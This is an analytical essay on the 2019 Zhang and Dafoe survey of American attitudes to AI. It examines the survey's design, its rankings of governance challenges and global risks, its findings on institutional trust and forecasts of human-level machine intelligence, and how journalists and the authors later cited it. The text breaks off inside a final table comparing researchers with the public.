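# The 2019 Zhang and Dafoe Survey of American Attitudes to AI, and the Dispute over Present and Catastrophic Risks

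## The dispute in 2018, the survey's design, and public support for governing AI

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), published in January 2019, reports a broad survey of what Americans think about artificial intelligence (AI) and who should govern it. The survey questioned 2,000 adults in June 2018. Both authors were political scientists. Baobao Zhang was then a doctoral candidate at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group at the University of Oxford. Their questions covered hiring software, data privacy, machines that could outdo people at almost any job, and human extinction. Few surveys had covered both present and catastrophic risks, and the people who studied one kind were often at odds with those who studied the other.

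### Two camps

One camp worked on present harms, which come from AI systems already in use and include discrimination, surveillance and loss of privacy. It also worked on who is accountable for them. The other camp worked on catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes death or damage on a global scale, mainly through a future system that is more capable than people and no longer under their control. The extreme case, human extinction or permanent collapse, is called existential risk.

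Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, made the first camp's case in a 2016 New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others had been warning about machines smarter than humans, and their warnings had attracted millions of dollars and prompted a series of conferences. Crawford dismissed this as "hand-wringing" and a distraction from problems that AI was already causing, above all the sexism and racism built into algorithms that sort people and target advertising at them. She ended by adding that the people talking loudest about superintelligence were "affluent white men", who perhaps had little else to fear from the technology. Zhang and Dafoe cite the essay on this point when they examine whether it is mainly men who worry about advanced AI.

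The essay makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that present harms are serious. The second, the distraction hypothesis, is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from them. A survey can measure whether the public takes present harms seriously. But a single round of interviews cannot show whether worry about one risk reduces the concern or research funding given to another, because that requires measuring change over time.

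Dafoe, who co-wrote the survey, had already made a case for the second camp's view. In November 2016 he and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* in MIT Technology Review. They were replying to Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had argued that few experts saw a threat. Dafoe and Russell argued that if a machine more intelligent than people pursues an objective people have given it, the results may be unpredictable and impossible to reverse. They wrote that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had stated this problem in 1960 and that nobody had solved it. Their case did not depend on advanced AI arriving soon, and they added that if people could ignore a danger because it was more than 25 years away, they could ignore climate change too.

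Much of that exchange was about what a survey can prove. Etzioni had asked researchers only when superintelligence would arrive. He counted the 67.5% who chose "more than 25 years" as seeing no threat, but Russell had given that answer and did see a threat. Bostrom had at least asked about harm in his earlier survey of highly cited AI researchers, and more than half of respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome from human-level AI at 15% or higher.

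The camps were less uniform than this pairing suggests. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists" and put Crawford and Etzioni in the same faction, along with Andrew Ng, who had likened worry about future AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. But Ng's objection, that the future is too uncertain to study, had nothing to do with discrimination, and many presentist researchers took little interest in social effects of any kind. Baum traced one strand of futurism to the principle that all lives count equally, including future ones, and noted the irony that the same principle underlies opposition to racial bias. Baum thought it more useful to distinguish people who wanted AI for its own sake from people who wanted it to benefit society.

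In the month that Zhang and Dafoe published, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the divide a mistake. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the appeal came partly from inside the second camp. Their paper gives each side a practical reason to read the other's work, even if the two disagree about which danger is greater. Policies and collaborations that people set up now for privacy or bias could shape what happens with far more capable systems, and people working on those problems could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning.

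### The funders and the method

The survey had two funders, one associated with each camp. The first was the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) announced with $27 million. Most of the money came from Omidyar Network, LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and the Knight Foundation. The donors talked about fairness, accountability and the hidden influence of algorithms on news, loans and jobs. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* lists media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles as the areas of the first grants. AI Now, the New York institute that Crawford co-founded, was among the recipients.

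Good Ventures, the second funder, is the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gave on the advice of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which according to its *The story behind our new name* worked for most of its history as the foundation's outsourced staff. In 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would make those risks a major priority. Good Ventures classed its gift of £323,646 to Oxford, for Dafoe's research on the global politics of advanced AI, under that heading, as it had two earlier gifts to Yale worth $299,320 together. The funder's priorities have little bearing on how respondents answered, but they may have influenced what Zhang and Dafoe asked. The survey covered subjects that concerned both camps, with bias in hiring software on the same list as system failures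 that might kill a tenth of humanity.

The polling firm YouGov ran the survey online from June 6 to 14, 2018, interviewing 2,387 members of its standing panel. People who volunteer for a panel are not a random sample of the country, so YouGov approximated one by matching these respondents down to 2,000 who resembled a target sample of adults in gender, age, race and education. It drew the target sample from the 2016 American Community Survey, a large official survey of the population.

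YouGov then weighted the sample in two rounds, which GovAI describes in its methodology appendix. It first pooled the 2,000 respondents with the target data and fitted a model that used age, gender, race, years of education and region to estimate how likely a person was to belong to the target. It sorted people into ten bands by this score and adjusted each band's weight to match the target. In the second round, it adjusted the weights to match the 2016 presidential vote and the population's combined breakdown by gender, age, race and education.

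The survey's weights did not include experience with computers, so they did not correct for it. Among respondents with some background in computer science or programming, 58% supported developing AI, compared with 31% of those without. If the online panel had a larger share of technical people than the country as a whole, the survey somewhat overstates enthusiasm for AI. The published figures do not show whether this happened.

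Zhang and Dafoe pre-registered their analysis, filing a plan before they analyzed the data so that they could not try one calculation after another until something looked significant. The survey described 13 AI policy problems, which it called governance challenges. To keep the questionnaire manageable, each respondent saw only five, chosen at random and shown one at a time in random order, so roughly 770 people judged each challenge. Respondents estimated how likely each challenge was to affect large numbers of people within ten years and rated how important it was for tech companies and governments to manage it carefully. They did not rank all 13 or have to choose which challenges should get more attention at the expense of others, which limits what the results can show about which camp the public favors.

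The survey's timing may also have affected the answers. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to Congress on April 10 and 11 about Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the center of a leak of Facebook users' data, and the firm announced its closure on May 2. Some eight weeks after the hearings, respondents rated data privacy and online manipulation among the most pressing of the 13 challenges. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that distrust of Facebook predated the scandal, since a pilot survey had already found it in July 2017. But they have no earlier data on the 13 challenges, so they cannot tell how much of the concern about privacy came from that spring's news. They caution more generally that their findings are "more suggestive than conclusive".

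### What 82% agreed to

Zhang and Dafoe took one question from a 2017 Eurobarometer, the European Union's official opinion survey, to compare American and EU opinion. It asked whether people agreed that robots and AI are technologies that require careful management. A random third of the American respondents read the statement in that form, a third read it about AI alone and a third about robots alone. The wording made no detectable difference to their answers. Across all three versions, 82% agreed and 6% disagreed, compared with 88% and 7% in the EU.

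Among people who took a position, roughly 93% in both the US and the EU agreed that AI needs to be managed. Overall agreement was slightly lower in the US, almost entirely because more Americans said they did not know (about 12%, compared with around 5% in the EU).

The figure is so close to unanimity partly because agreeing with the statement commits a person to very little. The statement doesn't specify who would manage the technology, under what rules or at what cost. Someone who wants Congress to license AI developers can agree with it, as can an executive who thinks a company's own review board is enough, or a person who has in mind the emergency stop on a factory robot. Disagreeing almost means favoring carelessness. Agree-or-disagree statements also tend to draw some agreement from people who have not thought about the matter.

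Opinion divides when a question names a specific practice. Zhang and Dafoe's 2020 paper notes that Democrats opposed police use of facial recognition much more than Republicans did, and that voters also split over how to regulate the algorithms that select what people see on social media. The 82% is therefore good evidence that very few Americans in 2018 rejected the idea of managing AI, but it is almost worthless as evidence of support for a federal statute, a licensing regime or a moratorium, because it doesn't show whether the same people would accept any of these or what they would give up for them.

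When Zhang and Dafoe asked about developing AI, 41% of respondents supported it, 22% opposed it, 28% were neutral and 10% did not know. Since 82% wanted AI to be carefully managed, at least 60% wanted careful management without opposing development. Support for development was far higher among college graduates (57%) than among people with a high school education or less (29%), and higher among men (47%) than women (35%). Zhang and Dafoe suggest that groups whose jobs are more exposed to automation may be less supportive.

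The preamble to this question probably made respondents slightly more favorable to AI. Before answering, each person read a definition of AI and five examples of its use, drawn at random from a list of 14. The list includes translation, spam filters and the diagnosis of skin cancer. It omits sentencing, hiring and weapons, and its closest example to surveillance is identifying people from their photos.

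### Whom the public trusted

Zhang and Dafoe asked people how much confidence they had in various bodies to *develop* AI in the public's best interests and, in a separate question, to *manage* its development and use. Again, each person judged five randomly chosen bodies. The table gives the share who had "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence, added up from the detailed results.

| Body | To develop AI | To manage AI |
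|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | not asked |
| US military | 49% | not asked |
| Tech companies in general | 44% | 42% |
| Microsoft | 44% | 38% |
| Google | 39% | 33% |
| Facebook | 19% | 21% |
| Partnership on AI (companies, academics and civil society groups) | not asked | 39% |
| United Nations | not asked | 29% |
| US federal government (to develop: "civilian government") | 30% | 27% |

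In their text, Zhang and Dafoe give 41% rather than 42% for tech companies as managers of AI, and 26% rather than 27% for the federal government, so the gap is still 15 points. About 750 people answered about each, so a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the one-point gap between universities and the military could be.

The empty cells matter more than the rounding because they mark questions that respondents were not asked. Universities and the armed forces ranked highest as developers of AI, but Zhang and Dafoe did not ask about them as managers, because they judged one of the two questions inappropriate for some bodies. The survey therefore can't be cited to show that Americans want the military or academics to oversee AI.

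Companies' lead over government in public trust depends on how the companies are labeled. People trusted "tech companies" more than nearly any specific company. They trusted Google to manage AI only about six points more than the federal government, and Facebook less than the government. No candidate for the job, including "tech companies", had the trust of a majority.

More than four in five Americans wanted AI carefully managed, but no organization they were asked about had the confidence of even half of them. Earlier research on genetically modified food and nanotechnology had found that people who distrusted the institutions also tended to be wary of the product. Zhang and Dafoe did not find this pattern for AI in their 2020 paper, where a person's trust in companies, government or international bodies did not predict whether that person supported developing the technology. They present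 this analysis as exploratory because it was not pre-registered. Their questions also asked only about acting in the public's interest, so a respondent could trust a federal agency's intentions while doubting its competence.

Distrust may itself make people want regulation. Zhang and Dafoe cite one study in which people who distrusted others wanted more government regulation even when they thought the government was corrupt. A follow-up they cite, with more extensive data, found that people prefer government regulation when they trust the government more than major companies, which would predict only lukewarm support among Americans in 2018. In a poll from the same year, half of Americans were unable or unwilling to say who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents rated each body separately and never had to pick one, so their answers are consistent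 with either explanation.

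## How the public ranked thirteen challenges, and what it said about catastrophe

Zhang and Dafoe used 13 governance challenges to study which of AI's problems the public thought should come first. They list surveillance, digital manipulation (the use of AI to spread fake and harmful content), cyber attacks and data privacy as the public's four highest priorities. The ranking comes from multiplying each challenge's average perceived likelihood by its average issue importance, not from respondents ordering the challenges themselves.

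### The order and how it arises

The table gives the results for the United States. The last column shows each challenge's place when the likelihood is for the whole world.

| Challenge | US likelihood | Importance (0 to 3) | Product | Place worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 69% | 2.56 | 1.77 | 1 |
| Data privacy | 67% | 2.62 | 1.75 | 4 |
| Digital manipulation | 69% | 2.53 | 1.74 | 2 |
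| Cyber attacks | 66% | 2.59 | 1.71 | 3 |
| Autonomous vehicles | 62% | 2.56 | 1.58 | 11 |
| Technological unemployment | 62% | 2.50 | 1.56 | 6 |
| Value alignment | 60% | 2.55 | 1.54 | 5 |
| Disease diagnosis | 60% | 2.52 | 1.52 | 10 |
| US-China arms race | 60% | 2.52 | 1.52 | 8 |
| Hiring bias | 60% | 2.54 | 1.52 | 9 |
| Autonomous weapons | 55% | 2.58 | 1.42 | 7 |
| Criminal justice bias | 56% | 2.53 | 1.41 | 12 |
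| Critical AI systems failure | 55% | 2.47 | 1.36 | 13 |

For surveillance the calculation is 0.69 × 2.56 = 1.77, and for critical AI systems failure it is 0.55 × 2.47 = 1.36. Zhang and Dafoe describe this multiplication as giving equal weight to likelihood and importance, but the ranking depends almost entirely on likelihood. The importance ratings run from 2.47 to 2.62, so the highest is only 6% above the lowest, while the highest likelihood is 26% above the lowest. If the challenges were ranked by importance alone, autonomous weapons would rise from 11th place to third, and digital manipulation would fall from third to joint eighth.

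The top and bottom of the ranking are still fairly robust. Rescaling both ratings to the same spread before adding them gives importance more weight, but it leaves the same four challenges at the top and critical failure at the bottom. The order in the middle is much less certain. About 770 people rated each challenge, so a gap of one or two points in likelihood could easily be chance, and the six challenges from autonomous vehicles to hiring bias are within three points of one another.

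### Whose issues came first

Surveillance and loss of privacy, both present harms, took the first two places. If they count as the first camp's issues, that camp's concerns ranked highest. But Crawford's New York Times essay was mainly about discrimination, and the two challenges on that subject ranked low, with hiring bias 10th and criminal justice bias 12th. Value alignment, which is closer to the second camp's central worry, came seventh. On the worldwide list, value alignment was fifth, hiring bias ninth and criminal justice bias again 12th. But critical AI systems failure, the only item that mentions the death of a large part of humanity, came last on both lists.

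Value alignment's 0.6-point lead over hiring bias in US likelihood is well within sampling error, but its lead of almost five points over criminal justice bias is probably real. The move from seventh to fifth place comes entirely from the likelihood ratings, because respondents rated importance only once, without reference to a country. They rated value alignment as 3.6 points more likely to affect large numbers of people around the world than in the US. The difference was largest for autonomous weapons, at 7.6 points.

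Several challenges are hard to classify as either present or catastrophic risks. Cyber attacks and digital manipulation involve people using AI to do harm on purpose, and the description of cyber attacks includes shutting down power grids and hospital networks. The description of the arms race includes "catastrophic accidents" that could involve nuclear weapons. Counting it as a catastrophic risk would put a second such item in the middle of the table.

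The wording of the descriptions may have moved some challenges up or down the ranking. Three descriptions include a possible benefit: AI could make hiring less biased than it is when humans decide, it could do the same for sentencing and parole, and autonomous weapons could reduce the number of soldiers on the battlefield. Those three challenges rank 10th, 11th and 12th for the US. The descriptions of surveillance and data privacy include no such benefit. The criminal justice description also mistakenly refers to less biased "hiring decisions" in a passage about courts. Some descriptions propose a policy, such as banning autonomous weapons or guaranteeing a good standard of living to people whose jobs disappear. A respondent who disliked the guarantee could rate that challenge as unimportant while worrying a good deal about unemployment. The effect of the topic can't be separated from that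 of the wording with these data, because every respondent who saw a challenge saw the same description of it.

### Harming people and killing a tenth of them

Respondents rated critical AI systems failure as less important to manage than value alignment, at 2.47 against 2.55, despite the scale of the deaths in its description. It covered AI in the military, power grids, highways and hospital networks, where accidents could cause "10 percent or more of all humans to die", which in 2018 meant more than 750 million people. Value alignment was about making AI "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", and its example was a machine that physically harms people while doing its programmed job.

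Zhang and Dafoe infer that respondents considered probability when rating importance, so a disaster that seemed improbable got a lower rating than a much milder harm that seemed likely. They repeated this interpretation in their 2020 paper. The table gives it some support, since respondents thought critical failure was less likely than value alignment problems.

The inference does not fit the rest of the results well. Autonomous weapons have the lowest US likelihood of all 13 challenges but the third-highest importance, and across the list the two ratings correlate at only about 0.4. Also, if people were multiplying probability by severity, a 55% chance of an accident that could kill a tenth of humanity would outweigh everything else on the list. The inference can hold only if respondents privately thought the chance was much lower than 55%, or if they were answering a vaguer question about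 whether failures of this general kind would affect many people.

Some respondents may have found the scenario far-fetched. About 11% called it "not too important" or "not at all important", compared with 8% for value alignment. That difference is small, and the gap of 0.08 in average importance is barely larger than chance would produce. People therefore rated mass death and individual injury almost equally, which needs explaining more than the slightly lower ranking of mass death.

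The average ratings are close together partly because Zhang and Dafoe assigned the overall average to respondents who said they did not know how important a challenge was. Between 11% and 15% gave that answer for each challenge, with the highest share for critical failure. The effect is small, since among those who gave a rating, critical failure averages about 2.46 and data privacy about 2.63.

The likelihood scale probably did more to blur the differences. The middle of its seven bands, 40–60%, was the most common choice for critical failure. People with no firm view tend to settle near the middle, so the 55% partly reflects uncertainty. Because every challenge was rated on the same scale, the order is more trustworthy than the percentages.

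Ratings varied more by age than by challenge. Zhang and Dafoe report that 85% of Americans older than 73 considered each challenge very important, compared with 40% of those under 38. Among all respondents, the share choosing "very important" differed by only 11 points between the highest-rated and lowest-rated challenges. People with a degree in computer science or engineering gave lower ratings to all the challenges.

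### AI among other global risks

Before answering questions about AI, each respondent considered five of 15 global risks, which Zhang and Dafoe adapted from a World Economic Forum list. They defined a global risk as something that could significantly harm at least 10% of the world's population. For each risk, respondents estimated the chance that it would happen within ten years and rated how much damage it would do, from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic).

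In 2018, Americans gave harmful consequences of AI an average likelihood of 45%, the same as synthetic biology and lower than the other 13 risks. Natural disasters had 69% and cyber attacks 68%. AI's impact score of 2.29 was the second lowest, just above the 2.25 for failure to address climate change. This comparison is better evidence than the 13 challenges of how AI catastrophe ranked among public fears, because it includes dangers unrelated to AI.

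Respondents rated the use of weapons of mass destruction among the least likely risks, at 49%, yet gave it the highest impact score, 3.04. This is another check on Zhang and Dafoe's suggestion that people may discount improbable disasters in their impact ratings too. Respondents could evidently rate a danger as both relatively unlikely and very bad when it was familiar.

As before, these percentages should be read with caution. Added together, respondents' average estimates imply that about eight of the 15 risks would occur within a decade, each harming at least a tenth of humanity. (Zhang and Dafoe assume the risks are independent, but the expected number doesn't depend on that.) They suggest that respondents may think the world is in a worse state than it is, or may have favored answers near the middle of the scale, and conclude that readers should not take the likelihoods literally.

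### Expectations of high-level machine intelligence

Later in the questionnaire, respondents read a definition of high-level machine intelligence as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median estimate was a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

The first of those medians is partly a product of how missing answers were handled. Respondents picked bands, which Zhang and Dafoe coded at values such as 50% or 70%, and the 13% who did not know were assigned the overall average of 54%. The median falls within this last group. Among those who gave an estimate, it is 50%. The public still expected the technology much sooner than specialists did. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 researchers who published at two leading machine-learning conferences,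 and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within about 45 years. The researchers had a stricter definition, under which machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But in a 2017 pilot using a definition based on an average human, members of the public again gave early dates.

Thirty-one percent of respondents supported developing such machines, 27% opposed it and 29% were neutral. When asked about the long-run effect on humanity, 34% expected harm, including 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". About 27% expected a good outcome, 21% expected a more or less neutral one, and 18% did not know.

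That 12% measures something different from the 9% probability that researchers, on average, gave to an extremely bad outcome. Each researcher spread 100% across five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, while each member of the public picked just one. If every American had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 9% and thought some other outcome more likely, none would have picked it, and the survey would have recorded 0%.

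No one can convert the public's answers into a probability either. Suppose that people picked the outcome they thought most likely. With five options, someone who picked "extremely bad" must have given it at least a 20% chance, and someone who picked another outcome could have given it up to 50%. Leaving out the people who did not know, the public's average probability of an extremely bad outcome could be anywhere from about 3% to 57%. The 12% is the share of people who chose the worst option, and because that option included the word "possibly", it would be wrong to say that they predicted extinction.

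Zhang and Dafoe, who also co-authored the survey of researchers, offer a better comparison. They scored outcomes from −2 to 2 and calculated an expected value for each researcher. The researchers averaged 0.08 and the public −0.17, so the researchers leaned very slightly toward a good outcome and the public slightly toward a bad one. The researchers' 9% is a mean that a worried minority pulled upward, and Grace and colleagues give a median of 5%.

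### Two readings and an 80% risk

The public's low concern about AI as a global risk seems to conflict with the finding that a third of them expect harm from advanced AI. One of Zhang and Dafoe's two explanations is that the average American may not regard AI as a substantial global risk. They note that this view would conflict with some expert assessments, and they call the gap a "fruitful area for efforts to educate the public", which assumes the experts are right. One of the two works they cite for the expert assessments is the World Economic Forum's 2018 report. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the Forum's experts rated the harmful consequences of new technologies, a category that included AI, as less likely and less damaging than other risks.

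Alternatively, Americans may worry about advanced AI without expecting it to cause harm within ten years. But respondents gave roughly even odds that such AI would exist by then. Zhang and Dafoe answer that the harm could come years after the AI does. That is possible, but they did not ask respondents when they expected the harm.

Zhang and Dafoe then calculate the implied risk of a global catastrophe if high-level machine intelligence arrives, assuming that AI can cause one only through such machines. On that assumption, the chance of catastrophe within ten years is the chance that the machines arrive multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if they do. Dividing the 45% for harmful consequences of AI by the 54% for the machines' arrival gives 83%, close to the 80% that Zhang and Dafoe report.

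Hardly any of this is a reliable measure of what people believed. The description of AI harm covered any "intended or unintended consequences" that did widespread damage to people, the economy or the environment, so respondents could have been thinking of job losses or cyber attacks that don't require advanced machines. The calculation treats both percentages as literal probabilities, although the authors had just advised against doing so for one of them. It also divides one group's average by another's, and the result may not match what any individual thought. Nor does the result fit well with the interpretation it accompanies, because if people saw an 80% risk within the decade, there is little reason to think they expected the harm later.

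When people rated how bad the harmful consequences of AI would be, 15% chose "catastrophic", close to the 12% who chose the worst outcome for high-level machine intelligence. The figures come from different questions, and only some respondents answered the first, so they may not describe the same people. But a minority of about that size could be very worried while the average respondent still placed AI near the bottom of a list of global risks, so the low ranking and the fear of catastrophe may not conflict.

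### Whether mainly men worried

The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the online version of the survey's chapter on the subject, reports that only 25% of women supported developing high-level machine intelligence, compared with 39% of men. Zhang and Dafoe call this noteworthy because some people claim that mainly men worry about advanced AI. They cite the psychologist Steven Pinker, for an argument from evolutionary psychology, and Crawford, for the remark about affluent white men.

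Low support for high-level machine intelligence is weak evidence of fear of catastrophe. People can oppose it because it would take jobs, or because they are wary of new technology in general. Women were also less supportive of AI in general, by 12 points, which accounts for much of the gender gap on high-level machine intelligence. When Zhang and Dafoe compared men and women with the same level of support for AI in general, that gap fell from 0.18 to 0.08 of a standard deviation and was no longer statistically significant. The question about extremely bad outcomes would have been a much better test, but they published no breakdown of it by gender.

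In the passage that Boing Boing quoted, Crawford's claim was about "the loudest voices" in the debate. The survey sampled the general public, so it cannot show who dominates conferences and newspaper columns. It is evidence against any suggestion that women in general were relaxed about advanced AI.

Another of its results bears on the reasoning behind Crawford's remark, which was that people who face discrimination have more immediate things to fear from AI. After adjustment for age, income, party and other characteristics, women rated hiring bias as no more important than men did, and non-white respondents rated it no higher than white respondents. If exposure to discrimination strongly shaped concern about biased AI, a difference should have appeared. But "non-white" covers groups with very different experiences, and most people chose the top rating, which left little room for a difference.

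### A warning about humanity's future

Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether a warning could change minds. They told all respondents that a US-China race to build military AI was beginning, and randomly assigned three-quarters of them to read one of three further messages. One argued for staying ahead of China. The other two shared a paragraph about catastrophic accidents but ended with different quotations. One quoted Elon Musk warning of a third world war, and the other quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization but added that well-managed AI could do good.

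The Hawking version did not change support for military investment in AI or for cooperation with China. The Musk version slightly reduced support for investment, with 46% agreeing, compared with 49% of those who read no further message. Both versions described the same accidents, so the Hawking result does not show that talk of catastrophe has no effect on people. The version's hopeful ending may have softened the warning. The experiment also did not test the distraction hypothesis, because respondents did not say after reading the warning how much they cared about privacy, bias or any other present harm.

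## Who cited the survey, and for what, from 2019 to 2022

Journalists reported on the survey within days. GovAI's page for Zhang and Dafoe's report lists coverage in Bloomberg, Vox, Axios and MIT Technology Review. The survey had so many results that two reporters could describe public opinion quite differently without making anything up.

### January 2019

In Vox on January 9, Kelsey Piper presented Americans as already worried about an AI catastrophe. The survey supports a weaker claim. About one person in eight chose the worst outcome offered for high-level machine intelligence, and a third expected some harm. But respondents also put AI near the bottom of a list of 15 global risks, so a writer could have reported with as much justification that Americans feared AI less than almost anything else on the list.

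A day later, Hao (2019) focused on governance in *Americans want to regulate AI but don't trust anyone to do it*. Both halves of that headline overstate the survey's results. Although 82% of respondents agreed that AI needs careful management, the statement they agreed with did not mention regulation. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI. Hao was more precise about trust in the article itself, writing that no institution had the trust of more than 50%.

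The subheading was worse. On January 10 it stated that the public thinks "AI is likely to cause more harm than good", but Zhang and Dafoe had asked whether the long-run effect would be good or bad only for high-level machine intelligence. Supporters of developing AI in general outnumbered opponents by almost two to one. A copy dated January 14 has "human-level AI" instead, so MIT Technology Review seems to have corrected it. The corrected version still describes the 34% who expected harm as "the public".

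Hao also wrote that people asked to rank their concerns put data privacy and cyber attacks at the top, with autonomous weapons just behind. Respondents did not rank their concerns, but this order is correct if only importance is considered.

Summarizing the findings, Dafoe told Hao, "There isn’t currently a consensus in favor of developing advanced AI". The near-even split over developing high-level machine intelligence supports this, though it shows no consensus against the technology either. Dafoe also warned that people might come to see AI development as illegitimate, or that it might provoke a political backlash. A survey taken in a single week could not test that forecast.

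On January 25 Zhang discussed the report on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. Zhang said that 15% of respondents expected advanced AI to be extremely bad, possibly leading to human extinction, but the published figure is 12%. Excluding "don't know" answers would raise 12% to about 15%, but in the same answer Zhang gave the "don't know" share as 18%, which is a share of all respondents. Zhang may have been thinking of a different question, about how much damage AI's harmful consequences would do, to which 15% answered "catastrophic".

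Zhang said news coverage gives the sense that people who worry about AI safety have a technical background. She challenged this with the survey's finding that women and people with low incomes or little education were the least supportive of developing AI. Low support is a loose measure of worry about safety. Better evidence is that people with computer science or engineering degrees rated the governance challenges as less important than other people did. Only 195 respondents had such degrees, and each rated five challenges, so about 75 rated any given one. That is enough to show the overall pattern, but too few to compare their views on, say, hiring bias and critical AI systems failure. The host, Ariel Conn, noticed that the 735 people with some programming or computer science experience seemed more concerned than the degree holders, and Zhang had no good explanation.

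At the end of the month, Piper discussed the findings on public radio, in Marketplace's *Will AI help humanity?* She separated doubts about existing AI systems from doubts about what AI would look like in ten years. Her examples of the first included an Amazon hiring algorithm that had used gender to identify likely software engineers. For the second, she cited experts' warnings about very powerful systems pursuing badly specified goals. She did not present either worry as a reason to neglect the other.

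The survey gives little support to the first half of that account, because it did not ask whether current systems were doing any good. Piper also told Marketplace that unemployment was a concern "a lot of the public mentioned". Respondents had read a description of it rather than raising it themselves. They rated it second-lowest in importance among the 13 challenges, although they thought it fairly likely.

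### The authors' own retellings

Later in 2019 Zhang wrote a policy brief, *Public opinion lessons for AI regulation*, for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It opens with Americans' near-unanimous wish for AI to be carefully managed, then discusses three uses of AI on which opinion is divided: facial recognition by police, algorithms that recommend content on social media, and lethal autonomous weapons.

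Zhang had to use other polls for the policy questions. Pew found that 56% of adults trusted the police with facial recognition. In a poll sponsored by the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, 79% of the state's voters backed a moratorium on government use of it. Pew asked about trust nationwide, while the Massachusetts poll was about a pause in one state, so the results conflict less than they seem to. A 2017 Harvard/Harris poll found the public evenly divided over whether to regulate how recommendation algorithms treat political viewpoints.

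Zhang used the 2018 survey mainly to justify the choice of cases, which were issues that Americans considered either highly likely to affect them or important to manage. Autonomous weapons met only the second criterion. But respondents rated every challenge well above "somewhat important" on average, so the same criteria would have allowed any of them, including critical AI systems failure. The survey was therefore as compatible with a brief about catastrophic accidents as with one about present applications.

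The brief gives the share who wanted careful management as 84%, while the report gives it as 82%. Zhang does not explain the difference, which is too small to affect the argument. It may come from the third of respondents who read the statement about AI alone. Zhang also wrote that explaining the security risks of an arms race can reduce support for military AI. The word "can" is accurate, since only one of the survey's two warnings about accidents reduced support.

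In February 2020 Zhang and Dafoe presented a shorter version of their report at a conference on AI, ethics and society. They kept the 13 challenges and the results on trust, but left out the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence, the question about extinction and the comparison with other global risks. The paper is seven pages long, so lack of space could explain the omissions. Someone who read only this version would learn that the public gave critical AI systems failure the lowest importance score, but not that a third of the same public expected harm from advanced AI.

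The shorter version is an improvement in one respect. Zhang and Dafoe sorted the challenges into three groups by likelihood, which avoids reading much into small differences in rank. The public's four highest priorities form the top group. Hiring bias and value alignment are in the middle group, rated on average about 7% less likely than the top group, and criminal justice bias and critical AI systems failure are in the lowest. Each camp has one central concern in the middle group and one in the lowest, so neither people who study discrimination nor people who study catastrophe can easily cite the list as a victory.

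The paper's purpose had also shifted a little, from educating the public about AI as a global risk to educating them about its "character, benefits, and risks". It cited *Discriminating Systems*, a report that Crawford co-wrote for the AI Now Institute, to support the view that people underrepresented in the tech industry should help shape AI.

*Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021), a review chapter for an Oxford handbook, drew on parts of the survey that had attracted less notice. Zhang reported that 59% of Americans earning over $100,000 supported developing AI, compared with 33% of those earning under $30,000. She discussed this alongside research on how AI systems had harmed women, non-white people and the poor, but added that nobody yet knew how the differences in attitude had formed. The income gap fits the idea that people resist a technology that harms them,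 but it also fits several other explanations, including unfamiliarity with AI.

The chapter also reports that most respondents assumed that Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging, and Netflix or Amazon recommendations did not use AI. They were more likely to say that virtual assistants and social robots did. This affects how to read all the general questions, since someone who opposes "AI" may be thinking of a robot in a film and have no view on software that screens job applicants. The 13 challenges are less affected because each came with a description of the use in question. Zhang said a central flaw of such research is that surveys often ask about AI without context for how or where it is used, a criticism that applies to the 2018 question about support for development.

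### A talk to effective altruists

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Zhang gave an online talk to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Many of them consider AI catastrophe a high priority. She acknowledged that the community had recognized the existential risks of unaligned AI, and cited machine-learning researchers' forecast of when AI would outperform people. From her own survey she reported three findings, all supported by the data: Americans wanted AI carefully managed, considered all 13 challenges important, and had low to moderate trust in the institutions responsible. She did not mention how many people expected extinction, although this audience was probably the most likely to want that figure.

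In the discussion afterward, Zhang suggested that concern about AI might follow a U-shaped curve. People with little expertise were fairly concerned, people with computer science or engineering degrees were less so, and many of the researchers who build the systems were concerned too. The moderator concluded that the public was, for once, "aligned with the experts". By then Zhang and her colleagues had asked researchers the question about governance challenges but had not yet published the answers.

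### Comparing the public with researchers

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people in September and October 2019 who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. As in the survey of the public, each person rated the importance of five challenges drawn from the same 13 topics. The table shows the average ratings for eight of those topics.

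| Challenge | Researchers (0 to 3) | US public (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice bias | 2.59 | 2.53 |
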